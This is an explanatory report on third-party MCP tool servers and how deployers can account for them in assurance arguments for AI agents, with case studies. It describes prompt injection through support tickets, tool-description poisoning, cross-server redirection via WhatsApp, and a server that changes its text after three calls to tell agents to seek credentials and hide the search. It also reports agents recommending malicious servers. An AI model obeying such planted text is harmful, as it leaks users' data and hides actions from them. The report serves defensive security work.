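# Third-party tool servers as unverified components in assurance arguments for AI agents

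## What third-party tool servers and assurance arguments are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A tool is a function that this software runs when the model calls it, such as searching a database, opening a support ticket or sending an email. The organisation that puts an agent into use, its deployer, seldom writes every tool itself. It connects the agent to tool servers, which are programs that provide tools. Third parties write many of these servers and run some of them. Agents usually connect to the servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

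An assurance argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Its author states a claim about the system, gives evidence, explains why the evidence supports the claim and lists the assumptions. A hospital that wants an agent to write appointment letters might prepare one for its board, and a bank might have to show one to an auditor. If the agent uses a third-party tool server, the argument has to cover a program that the deployer did not write and may not be able to inspect.

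### How an assistant sends an email

Suppose a clerk asks an office assistant to tell a customer that her order will arrive late. A model without tools can only draft the text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model usually lists steps and the user carries them out one by one, finding the document, creating the ticket and sending the email. The model gets no record of the results, so anything it says about them is a guess. With an email tool, the assistant can send the message and check whether it was sent.

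Under MCP, three pieces of software share this job. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server is the program that offers the email tool. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to only one server, so an assistant with an email server and a calendar server contains two clients. The deployer runs the host and its clients, or at least configures them. The publisher is whoever writes or operates the server. The language model often runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it, and it never connects to a server directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, explains that the host mediates every exchange.

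The email then goes out like this:

1. The client asks the email server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool. The entry has a name, say `send_email`, an explanation in ordinary language of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, meaning a formal list of the inputs it expects (here a recipient, a subject and a body). Together these make up the tool description.
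3. The host merges the entries from all its servers into one list and gives that list to the model along with the clerk's request.
4. The model picks `send_email` and fills in the three inputs.
5. The host intercepts this call, asks the clerk to confirm it if the deployer has set things up that way, and passes it through the client to the server.
6. The server's code sends the email and returns a result, such as a line of text confirming that the message went. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it before replying to the clerk.

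The model's choice of tool has no close equivalent in ordinary software, where a programmer reads the documentation of an email service, writes the call and tests it, and the program makes the same call from then on. An agent's model makes a new choice each time, while the system is in use, by reading text that the publisher wrote. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, describes them as "model-controlled" for this reason. The page recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call but does not require it, so an application can comply with the protocol without ever asking a person to approve a call.

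The host determines what the server receives. One design principle in the Model Context Protocol project's account of the architecture is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. If the host follows this principle, the email server receives the whole email (recipient, subject and body) but nothing else from the clerk's chat. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more information. The host then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data for the model to read, and prompts, which are templates for talking to the model.

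The specification also lets a server change its list of tools over time, and a host can subscribe to notices of these changes. The protocol doesn't guarantee that every notice arrives, so the Model Context Protocol overview advises hosts to keep requesting the list as well.

### Local and remote servers

A local server, such as one that reads files from a laptop's disk, runs on the deployer's own machine. The host starts it as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the channels that the operating system gives every program. A remote server runs on its operator's infrastructure, and the client reaches it over the web, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* explains. Sentry, whose product records software errors, runs a remote server on its own platform. A local server typically has a single client, while a remote one typically has many, belonging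 to different deployers.

For an assurance argument, the important difference between local and remote servers is who decides what code runs. The publisher of a local email server writes the program, but the deployer holds a copy. That copy doesn't change until a person or an automatic updater replaces it, and until then the deployer can at least examine the files. With a remote server, the deployer has only an address and usually a login credential, and the operator can replace the program at any time without telling anyone.

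A local server runs on the user's own machine, but it can still send data elsewhere. A local email server, for example, has to send each message to a mail provider, and nothing in the protocol stops it from contacting other computers as well. People use "MCP server" for both local and remote servers, which makes the two easier to confuse. Gaire and colleagues relay a warning from another researcher, Traub, that this confusion leads people to misjudge what each can reach.

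### From November 2024 to July 2026

Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with an outside system. Vendors then offered their own plugin schemes, such as OpenAI's plugins, which gave tools a standard form but tied them to one company's models. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five AI applications and ten internal systems, which need fifty connectors. If all of them use one protocol, each application and each system needs to support it only once, so developers write fifteen implementations instead.

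Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the first release, which included the specification, ready-made servers for products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and support for local servers in the company's desktop application. Tools for building remote servers were to follow. In a piece with the same title, published on launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described servers as processes that the desktop app ran, so anyone using a server at that stage had a copy of it on their own computer.

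OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, began to support the protocol in March 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). That year, contributors also added OAuth, a widely used way for a person to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Most servers had run locally until then, and GitHub credits OAuth with making remote servers practical for companies.

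That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted MCP. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was calling MCP the de facto standard in its security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

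The protocol's current revision, its fifth, dates from 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The main change is to how connections work. In earlier versions, each connection began with a handshake, after which a remote server could maintain a session across requests. Now every request carries all the protocol information the server needs, so any of an operator's machines can answer it. In announcing the revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits for building clients and servers. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users, though it shows how much software now includes the protocol. The project plans to release the next revision on 30 March 2027.

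### Plugins and skill packages

Besides tool servers, deployers add other outside parts to agents, including skills and plugins. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it, such as instructions for formatting the company's invoices. A plugin is a bundle that a user installs in one step, and it may contain skills, tool servers or both. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a talk by the engineer James Hood, teams at Amazon create, share and install agent configurations that include MCP servers and skills.

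Skills closely resemble third-party tool servers. Both add somebody else's text to what the model reads, and both may cause somebody else's code to run. The main difference is that a skill has no server of its own that exchanges messages with the host. A skill is more like a local server than a remote one because it is a set of files that stay the same until an update replaces them. But if its instructions tell the model to fetch a web page, the content of that page can change at any time.

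### The parts of an assurance argument

Safety engineers developed this kind of argument on industrial systems. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome recommend a document that sets out the safety claims for a system and the evidence and arguments that support them. They recommend starting it early and revising it as the system develops. Their worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises on handling explosive dusts in industry. Its safety case made six claims, including that the program calculates correctly, resists tampering and seldom fails unnoticed. The developers had to justify these claims to a level that allowed a dangerous result in somewhere between one in a hundred and one in a thousand consultations. Their evidence included statistical tests, analysis of the source code and records from earlier use of one component.

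A very small argument about the email assistant could run to four lines:

- Claim: the assistant does not email customer data to anyone outside the company.
- Reasoning: the assistant can send email only by calling `send_email`, and the host blocks any call that names an outside recipient.
- Evidence: in 500 test runs, testers tried to get the assistant to write to outside addresses, and the host blocked every such call.
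- Assumption: the email server delivers each message to the recipients named in the call and to nobody else.

This is a reasonable argument because the evidence bears on the reasoning and the author has written the assumption down where a reviewer can find it. Many arguments leave their assumptions unstated because people find it hard to notice what they are taking for granted.

Suppose a reviewer objects that the server might send its publisher a hidden copy of every email. This objection is a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The 500 tests don't rule this out, because they recorded the calls that left the host, and a hidden copy would appear only in the mail that left the server. The claim could therefore be false even if every test result is correct. Another defeater might concern the evidence, for example that the testers used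 last month's version of the host and someone has since rewritten the rule that blocks outside addresses.

Once someone raises a defeater, the author has to address it. Capturing the server's outgoing mail might show that the worry is unfounded, at least for the messages captured. Sending all mail through a company-run gateway that refuses outside addresses would make the hidden copy harmless if the server had no other way to send data out. If neither is possible, the author can make a weaker claim, such as that the assistant never asks the server to write to an outsider. The tests support that claim, but it covers much less than the company wanted to know.

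### Software of uncertain pedigree

Relying on software made by others is an old problem. Safety engineers call such software SOUP, "software of uncertain pedigree", when its development is unknown or nobody can show that it met a standard. The term covers code libraries, compilers, operating systems and complete devices that contain software. Bishop and colleagues did not advise engineers to avoid SOUP. It cuts costs, some systems would take impossibly long to build without it, and a product with many users can become very reliable as they report faults and its makers fix them. But evidence of that reliability is hard to get, because the engineer usually has a "black-box" with little design documentation. SOUP also often contains extra functions that the application does not need and that might interfere with it. DUST-EXPERT itself depended on Microsoft Windows and on other companies' programming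 tools.

### Why part of the argument lacks evidence

For ordinary SOUP, long use can make up for some of the missing documents. Bishop and colleagues give a formula for the worst case that an engineer should expect:

MTTF(t) ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, t is how long the software has been in use, N is the number of faults in it at release, d is how many times a fault makes the software fail before someone fixes it, and e is the constant 2.718. A program with 10 faults, each fixed after its first failure, and 1,000 years of total use across all its users has a mean time to failure of at least about 272 years. If an upgrade adds 5 new faults and has had only 10 years of total use, the minimum that the formula guarantees drops below 5.4 years.

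A tool server fits the definition of SOUP, but the formula is of limited use for assessing it. The formula needs a known history of use for a known version, and the deployer of a remote server may know neither the history nor the version. It also relies on users noticing and reporting the failures that faults cause. DUST-EXPERT's developers could accept Windows partly because a user would see if it crashed or froze. But an email server can copy every message to its publisher without crashing, and the clerk would see the same confirmation as before.

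The deployer of the email assistant can read the host's settings, test the model and record every call and reply. It can also inspect a local server's files, if it has staff who can understand them, but it can see only the messages going in and out of a remote server. Engineers draw a trust boundary between the parts of a system whose behaviour they rely on and the parts whose behaviour they do not, and a remote server naturally falls outside it. But the company's claim that customer data does not leave by email covers the whole system, including the program that sends the mail.

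## Tracing what a tool server can change, and how it has gone wrong

The argument for the email assistant assumed that the server delivers each message to the recipients in the call and nobody else. An author can find more such assumptions by following one tool call, from installing the server to the model reading the reply, and noting everything that comes from outside the company. The publisher supplies the server's code, the description that the model reads and the input format. Other outsiders often supply the libraries that the code depends on, the machine at the other end of a network connection and some of the data in the reply. Any of these six can change without the others, so an inventory of tool servers needs an entry for each.

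### One call, from installation to reply

A local tool server's code can run before the assistant sends it anything. npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, allows a package to run a script during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, describes a package that imitated the name of the official tool server for Postgres databases and sent the computer's name to an outsider when installed. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) describes a similar package that also collected user names and the email addresses of people who had worked on the same project.

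Other malicious servers run their harmful code when the host starts them. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported on two servers on GitHub that were advertised as letting an assistant look up a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), they installed one program that steals data and another that tampers with the clipboard. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports that this happened before the first tool call. Even if a deployer had set the host to ask a person about every call, the first request would have come after the programs were installed.

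An unconfined local server can read whatever the user who started it can read, including keys and passwords for other systems. A remote server can't access the deployer's machine this way, but it handles every input the model sends it and can use any login credential the deployer gave it.

Most servers also depend on libraries written by others, which run with the same access as the server's own code. Pinning a server to one version does not always pin these dependencies. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that pinned servers silently fetched new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight.

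When the model calls a tool on a remote server, the call goes to whatever machine currently answers at that server's address. The security company OX looked at 15,465 publicly listed servers. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some had addresses on expired domains and others sat behind consumer tunnels, which are services that give a home computer a public address. Anyone who registers an expired domain can receive the calls that agents still send to it.

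The operator of an endpoint may also be running someone else's code. The security company UpGuard (2026) studied servers on the marketplace Smithery in April and found that the most used server for working with GitHub ran on Smithery's computers but took its code from one person's GitHub account. Anyone who broke into that account could have changed the server for all its users.

The tool server's reply arrives last, and an outsider may have written it. Willison (2025) summarised an attack that the security company Cato demonstrated against a server from Atlassian, which makes software for handling support requests. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions for the model. When an employee asks the assistant to handle the ticket, the model follows those instructions with the employee's access, for example by copying internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read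 it. Nobody had to tamper with Atlassian's server, which only returned the ticket.

### How text alone can redirect an agent

Because the model reads the tool descriptions each time it chooses what to do, a false sentence in one of them can take effect immediately. Suppose the description of a currency converter includes an instruction to first open the user's address book and put the contents in a field called "notes". If the model complies, it calls the address book tool, and the host runs that call like any other. The model then calls the converter with the addresses attached. The deployer had approved all the code that ran, and a scanner for malicious code would find none. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Models follow planted instructions only some of the time, but the attacker gets another try with every request.

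Changes to the input format can do similar damage. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, lists hidden inputs and malicious default values among the ways to corrupt a tool's schema. If the publisher of the email tool added a fourth input called "context", the model might fill it with the rest of the clerk's chat. The server would then receive the whole conversation even though the host was following the design principle that a server should not read it, because the model would have put it in the call.

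One server's text can also change how the model uses another server's tools, because the host merges the descriptions from all servers into one list. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes how the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp in April 2025. The user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server with a harmless-looking tool. The second server later changed its tool's description, and the new text led the model to send the user's chat history to the attacker through the WhatsApp server. The servers did not need to communicate, because the model reads from all connected servers and can call all of them. Keeping servers apart therefore does not prevent this attack.

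A deployer therefore has to judge a server together with the assistant's other tools. A currency converter is a small risk in an assistant with no other tools, but a larger one in an assistant that can also read the address book and send email.

### What the inventory should record

The table lists the six entries and a seventh for what the deployer grants. A hash, or fingerprint, is a short value computed from a file or text, and it changes whenever the original is edited. A commit is a saved state of a project's source code.

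| Entry | What to record | What the deployer of a remote server can know |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Publisher, source repository, commit, version, hash of the installed package | The operator's name and whatever version the operator states |
| Dependencies | Every library, with its version and hash | Usually nothing |
| Description | The full text that the model receives, with its hash and the date | All of it, but only as of the last request |
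| Input format | Every input, its default value and whether the task needs it | All of it, but only as of the last request |
| Network endpoint | Address, operator, whose code runs there, and other addresses that the server contacts | The address, but not where the operator sends data next |
| Returned data | Who can write the content, and which other tools the same agent can call | The same as for a local server, if the operator explains its sources |
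| Access granted | Credentials, permissions, the data within reach, and the employee who answers for the server | All of it, since the deployer decides it |

Several of these items come from published advice. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by a company that sells a browser for businesses, recommends recording the repository, commit, version and package hash of every skill and server. Microsoft (2026) recommends that every third-party server have a documented owner before it goes into production. An empty cell is also useful, because it shows where the assurance argument depends on an assumption. For a remote email server, for example, the dependencies cell will probably stay empty.

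The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance offers a way to check the list for gaps. It sorts 34 threats into twelve categories:

- Identity and access: weak authentication, and missing or faulty access control.
- Input: failure to check inputs, and failure to keep data separate from instructions.
- Protection of data and code: poor confidentiality, and no check that code and content are genuine.
- Networks: insecure sessions and connections, and poor isolation of servers on a network.
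- Running the servers: badly drawn trust boundaries and privileges, no limits on resource use, weaknesses in the supply chain, and too little logging.

The first six entries cover the input, genuineness and supply chain categories fairly well. The seventh is included because the first six contain little about authentication or access control, which depend largely on what the deployer grants. Resource limits and logging belong in the deployer's own settings, and an inventory of servers will not show if they are missing.

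The coalition lists 34 threats but considers only seven specific to MCP, including tool poisoning, lookalike names and unauthorised servers. Another eight are known threats that take a different form under MCP, and the remaining 19 would be familiar to any security team. The list shows what could go wrong but not how often, so the cases below are a better test of whether the inventory would have helped.

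### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, using code copied from Postmark's official server on GitHub. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 sent email as they should. Version 1.0.16 had one extra line of code, which added a hidden recipient to every message, so the publisher received a copy of every email that users' assistants sent through it. This is a real case of the defeater that a reviewer raised against the email assistant in the previous section.

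Koi, the security company that discovered the copying, says its automated monitoring flagged the new version because the package's behaviour had changed. Each call returned a normal confirmation, so the model received no sign of the copying. After Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Users trusted the name and the record of earlier versions. Postmark states that it had never published its server on npm, so the name was misleading from the start. Anyone who filled in the publisher entry by checking Postmark's documentation could have rejected the package before the bad version existed. The version and hash would have shown that 1.0.16 was new, but not what was wrong with it. Once OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed that version as malicious on 26 September, a company with version numbers in its inventory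 could search for affected machines. The description entry would not have helped, because the attack did not need to alter it. A list of the addresses the server contacted might also have looked normal, since the extra copies travelled as ordinary email.

The figure of 300 affected organisations, often repeated in press reports, is a guess by Koi. Its researcher took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as one organisation. Assuming 10 to 50 emails a day from each then gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in all. If those dates are right, the package became malicious after two days and had only one busy week, which doesn't fit Koi's description of a tool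 that developers had relied on for months. Downloads also outnumber users, so the number of victims could be far below 300.

### Descriptions that changed after approval

In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published a walk-through of tool poisoning in a finance department. The department has built an agent with access to its supplier records, its email and a third-party server that checks suppliers' bank details. A manager has approved the third-party server, but nobody has done a security review. The attack then goes like this:

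1. A developer of the third-party server updates the tool's description. The name and the short summary that users see stay the same, but the longer text now includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next call. The text presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud.
2. The agent picks up the new description. In some configurations this does not trigger a new approval.
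3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent retrieves the invoices with the analyst's own permissions and sends the summary to the third-party server.
4. The server returns a believable answer and passes the summary on to the attacker.

The finance team relied on a one-time approval, but the tool's description changed afterwards. Comparing a hash of the description with the approved version's hash before the agent used the new text would have exposed the change at step 1. The input format entry offers another chance to catch the problem at step 3, because the call included an extra input that a check of bank details does not need.

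Microsoft constructed this attack as an example. The Hacker News (2026) also describes it as a pattern, not a report on a victim. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against business agents in 2026, but gives no details of any organisation. The walk-through is good evidence that each step is possible with ordinary permissions, but it doesn't show how likely the attack is.

Two months later, researchers at the security company Pillar found a real server that changed its text after approval. Fogel's report calls the campaign Deadbugz. The server offered two working tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. It counted each client's calls and, after the third, began to return different tool descriptions and prompts. These contained instructions for the agent to look for passwords, access keys and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user.

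Because of the delay, a reviewer who connected, read the descriptions and tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong. Pillar's researchers made three harmless requests, watched the text change and then confirmed the behaviour in the server's public source code.

The inventory has to cover prompts as well as tools to catch this, because Pillar's test produced the hidden instructions through a prompt. A hash from the day of approval is only useful if the host keeps comparing it with what the server currently returns, and Fogel recommends that hosts ask for new approval when the two differ. The code entry would not have changed, because the malicious text was in the program from the beginning. Reading the code would have been enough for the deployer of a local copy. The deployer of the remote version could have read the public source, but would have had to assume that the operator was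 running it.

The campaign seems to have achieved little. On 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposals to change a project's files) to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Most would have added the server to a project's settings. When Pillar reviewed the requests, the projects had closed 19 and accepted none. Fogel names no victims.

### Lookalike servers

An attacker who impersonates a well-known server does not have to wait for a later update. In its April 2026 study, UpGuard took 43 brand names from verified servers and searched public registries for unverified servers with the same names. It found between 3 and 15 for every verified one. UpGuard did not show that any of these was malicious, and programmers often write a connector for a product they like and name it after the product. It also found misspelt server names in a collection of 18,000 settings files for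 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although most differed only in their capital letters. The study shows that an attacker could list a lookalike server in a public registry and that users might choose it by mistake.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor. The monitor's AI-generated entry *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* describes an attack observed over four months, but then states that no incident has occurred. The attack resembles a campaign that Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) had already reported in February and UpGuard (2026) retold in May as a four-month operation, so it is safer to treat them as one case.

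In that case, the attackers copied a server that lets an assistant read health data from Oura rings. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, had written the original. Straiker found at least five GitHub accounts that had copied the project and credited each other as contributors, and it judged these accounts to be fake. Another account then published the malicious version, and a registry called MCP Market listed it. The displayed source code matched Korbak's, but the archive that users downloaded had one additional file, which installed a program that steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

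People who installed it trusted the registry listing and the apparent community around the project. Straiker says the contributor list was the giveaway, because it included the fake accounts but not Korbak. Anyone who kept an inventory of the publisher and the original repository would have had reason to ask why they differed. Comparing the downloaded archive with the original project's files would have revealed the extra one. Straiker's reference to thousands of exposed developers is best read as an estimate of how many people could have come across the server.

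The same malware spread much more widely that spring. Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a wave that peaked in April, and more than 800 of them were disguised as skills or MCP servers. One was advertised as connecting an assistant to Databricks, a data analysis platform, through 263 tools, but its download contained three files and no server. A reviewer who opened the archive to fill in the code entry would have seen this within minutes. Island also counted more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation. That figure is not an estimate of victims, and the three most popular downloads Island names were not tool servers.

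Checking the publisher's name would have stopped most of these impostors, but a package published under a genuine name can still be compromised. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that in November 2025 a self-spreading program compromised the server package published under the name of Postman, a company that makes developer tools. The publisher's name was correct, so only the version and hash could distinguish the compromised package from the earlier ones.

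### A fault with no attacker

Asana, which sells project management software, launched its own remote MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at another. According to Lyons in The Register, Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, and its incident report did not explain the bug. The data at risk included project details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers.

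TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the platform was leaking data for a month, but in a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers only that the bug could have exposed information. Each user's access limits still applied, so no one could browse everything. The figure of 1,000 is therefore an estimate of customers whose data was at risk, and strangers may have read the data of far fewer.

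Here the publisher was genuine and the description had no hidden instructions. Customers trusted Asana to keep their data separate, and the fault was apparently present from the launch, so monitoring the server for changes would not have caught it. Even if customers could have pinned the server to its first version, they would have kept the bug. Asana found the problem itself, and listing the server in an inventory would not have revealed it sooner.

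The inventory could still have limited the confusion afterwards. A customer who had recorded that the server was shared with other companies, and which projects it could reach, would have known which data to check when the notice arrived. Someone writing an assurance argument would also have seen in advance that any confidentiality claim depended on Asana keeping its customers' data separate.

### Servers missing from the inventory

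All of this assumes that the server is in the inventory. Koi says that developers adopt AI tools on their own and that the servers they add skip the usual supplier review. The Coalition for Secure AI calls these shadow servers. Straiker believes that most organisations can't see which servers their developers have installed. Koi and Straiker both sell products that address the problem, and neither supports its claim with a survey, but the claims are plausible because adding a server can take one edit to a settings file. The Deadbugz pull requests would have made that edit in projects that many people share.

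Agents also add servers, or help people add them. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a free server for the retailer Walmart, both recommended a malicious repository. When asked to find a skill, Claude Code repeated a malicious project's installation instructions in one run but refused to recommend the project in others. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents also installed genuine but abandoned servers they had learned about from their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in those servers.

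Malware can also add a server. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analysed a group of malicious npm packages that set up their own MCP server on the victim's computer and registered it with coding assistants such as Cursor. The victim had installed what looked like an ordinary library and would have had no reason to report a new tool server.

UpGuard advises security teams to start by asking development leads which servers they use. This is quick but finds only the servers that somebody remembers adding. Searching the settings files on every machine would also find servers added by agents or malware, if the search covers every host application and treats "HubSpot" and "hubspot" as possibly different servers. Microsoft suggests monitoring for new outside addresses that an agent contacts, which can reveal a remote server but may miss a local one that never uses the network. Whoever writes the assurance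 argument should state which of these methods produced the inventory, and when. A search of laptops on 1 December supports a claim only about the servers in those laptops' settings that day, because an agent could add another the next morning.

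## Weighing what publishers, registries and marketplaces vouch for

Some cells in the inventory stay empty after a deployer has filled in what they can, and evidence from other people can seem to fill them. Publishers label their tools, registries check who owns a name, marketplaces award badges and users leave stars. Each of these supports a narrow claim that is easy to mistake for a broader one. For the email assistant, the argument needs evidence that the server delivers each message to the recipients in the call and nobody else.

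### Hints from the publisher

Publishers can add annotations to a tool, which are short labels describing its behaviour. Apart from a display title there are four, each either true or false:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something and not only add to it.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same inputs is safe.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with people or systems outside a closed set of data.

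If the publisher omits a tool's four annotations, the defaults assume the worst on each. The Model Context Protocol project requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they don't trust, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, and the contributors left each client to decide.

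An annotation therefore gives only the publisher's description of a tool, which may not match how the tool behaves. Even a truthful annotation can fail to reveal an important risk. The malicious version of postmark-mcp could have had the same annotations as the harmless version before it. Both versions sent email to outsiders, and none of the four labels distinguishes a recipient the user chose from one the publisher added.

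Publishers also follow different definitions of "destructive". The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so sending an email might not count as destructive. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, publishers must label any irreversible action as destructive, including sending a message that can't be unsent.

The difference matters because hosts act on the labels. Anthropic explains that Claude can run read-only tools without asking for confirmation of each call, but always prompts the user before running destructive tools. A false read-only label can therefore remove the prompt at which a clerk would have refused the call. Anthropic attributes 30% of the rejections from its directory to missing annotations. OpenAI also rejects annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour, and a developer's forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes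 one such rejection. A program can easily detect a missing label, but to find a false one, somebody has to inspect and test the tool and compare the label with what it does.

A publisher's warnings are more believable than its reassurances, because it gains little by falsely calling a tool destructive. A deployer can therefore require confirmation for every tool labelled destructive, whoever the publisher is.

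### Proof of who owns a name

The official MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol project launched as a preview in September 2025, is a public list of servers and where to get them. It doesn't store their code, which stays on npm, a similar package registry or the operator's machines. Each server's name begins with a GitHub account (`io.github.username/server`) or a domain written backwards (`com.example/server`). Publishers must prove they control that account or domain.

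An entry is therefore good evidence that its publisher controlled the account or domain at the time, but not that they represent the company whose product the server is named after. Anyone could open a GitHub account called "postmark-tools", prove they own it and publish an email server from it. SafeDep, which sells software security tools, notes in *The State of MCP Registries* that lookalike names are still a problem despite these checks. The MCP Registry's terms forbid publishers from falsely implying an affiliation, but this is a promise by the publisher rather than a check by the registry.

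The proof is most useful to a deployer who already knows the right domain and can compare it with the server's name, although an attacker who had taken over the genuine account would still pass the check. The proof covers only the name, and publishers report the rest of the entry themselves, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when it launched the registry.

### Signatures and build provenance

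A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a key approved a file, and that nobody has altered the file since. If the key belongs to Postmark, either Postmark released the file or somebody stole its key. The signature doesn't show what the file does. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the version with the hidden recipient as easily as the versions without it.

Build provenance is a signed record of the source code a package was built from, usually made by the service that built it. It supports the claim that the package matches a given commit, but not that the commit is harmless. SafeDep reported two attacks that show the difference. Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to language models, installed a credential-stealing program that was not in the project's source on GitHub. Anyone who required a record linking the package to its source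 would have had a reason to refuse it. In the other attack, somebody pushed forged commits to two projects, hugo-paper and mevn-cli, so the malicious code was in the source, and a package built from those commits could have had accurate provenance.

Both kinds of evidence concern a file that the deployer can get a copy of. They are much weaker for a remote server, which can run entirely different code from what is in its public repository, as OX's researcher points out in The Hacker News.

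Often there is no signature or provenance record to check. In *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official registry, Kraishan (2026) describes signing and provenance as largely absent from MCP, although older package registries have developed both.

### Server authentication

In one of the two checks people call "authentication", the server proves its identity to the client with a web certificate. This shows that the client has reached whoever controls the domain, but not that the publisher the deployer approved still controls it, because anyone who buys the domain after it expires can obtain a new certificate for it.

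In the other check, the client proves to the server that it may use the tools, usually with an OAuth token. This supports the claim that strangers cannot call the tools on a customer's behalf, but it does not show that the operator treats the customer's data properly.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the protocol's rules for this second check from the first release, which had none, to the July 2026 revision. An important change in June 2025 required clients to name the server each token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another service. Servers written earlier may still follow the older rules, so "uses OAuth" is a weak claim unless the author states which revision the server follows.

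*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of the servers it audited on the public internet did not use OAuth. Some of these may use another kind of key, and a server that only reports the weather may not need a login. The paper also reports 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the server's computer without access controls, which is harder to justify.

Padilla also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between two measurements within three days. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, though developers trying out temporary servers could produce the same pattern. In either case, a deployer who checks such a server may have evidence about something that no longer exists a few days later.

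### What registries and marketplaces review

The official MCP Registry guarantees very little about the servers it lists. Its maintainers' policy is to remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that do not work, but not servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. They have little capacity to look for problems, and they tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". After a removal, the entry's details stay available with the status "deleted", and marketplaces that have copied the entry must act on the new status themselves.

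A listing in the official registry shows only that a server has not been caught breaking a few rules, and anyone relying on it should allow that nobody may have checked the server. The registry leaves scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Each of them might assume that another has scanned the server, and npm hosted the malicious package postmark-mcp until its publisher deleted it. If three marketplaces copy the same entry from the official registry, their listings together provide only one piece of evidence.

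Anthropic and OpenAI run directories with stricter rules:

| Directory | Checks before the listing or label | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Whether the publisher controls the account or domain | Removal of malware and spam, largely when somebody reports them |
| Anthropic, Community label | Automatic scan against its directory policy | Ongoing reviews, but the developer can change the tools at any time |
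| Anthropic, Verified label | The same scan, then a functional test of each tool | The same as for Community |
| OpenAI | The publisher's identity, then automated or manual checks of the server and its tools | Regular comparison of the server's tool definitions with the published ones |

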